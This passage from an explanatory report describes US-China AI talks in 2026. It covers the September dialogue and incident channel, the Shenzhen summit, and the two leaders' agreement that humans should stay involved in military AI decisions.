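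Two or three cases cannot establish a rule, and these aren't independent, since people understood K3 through their memory of DeepSeek. The circumstances also differed. Trump was raising tariffs on China in the spring of 2025, but in the summer of 2026 he was preparing to welcome Xi to Washington, which may be one reason no ban followed.

### Talks between the rivals

On 21 July, a day after the Axios report about a ban, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for the first dialogue on AI between the two governments since Trump's return to office. Trump and Xi had discussed the subject in May, so K3 can't have been the original reason for the talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators still saw the talks as part of the race and thought Washington wanted them because it feared Beijing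 was gaining an advantage.

The September summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but nobody had made clear what kind of incident would justify using it. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that there were no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

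American officials used competition with China to argue for different policies. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Kratsios supported dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated the rivalry as a reason to talk. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

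Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a brief hug and much mutual praise. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had announced its new chip restrictions. At the summit, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

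Trump and Xi did agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that this had nothing to do with competition. But he also called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On that view, any American company that slowed down would weaken the country's defences. Amodei had argued in 2025 that a lead also gives a country time to work on safety, so a lead can be a reason either to hurry or to believe that there is time to pause.

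*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military pledge will work. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each country holds back only if it thinks the other probably will too. A pledge that nobody can check gives neither side much reason to trust the other more, though a working incident channel might keep an accident from reducing that trust.
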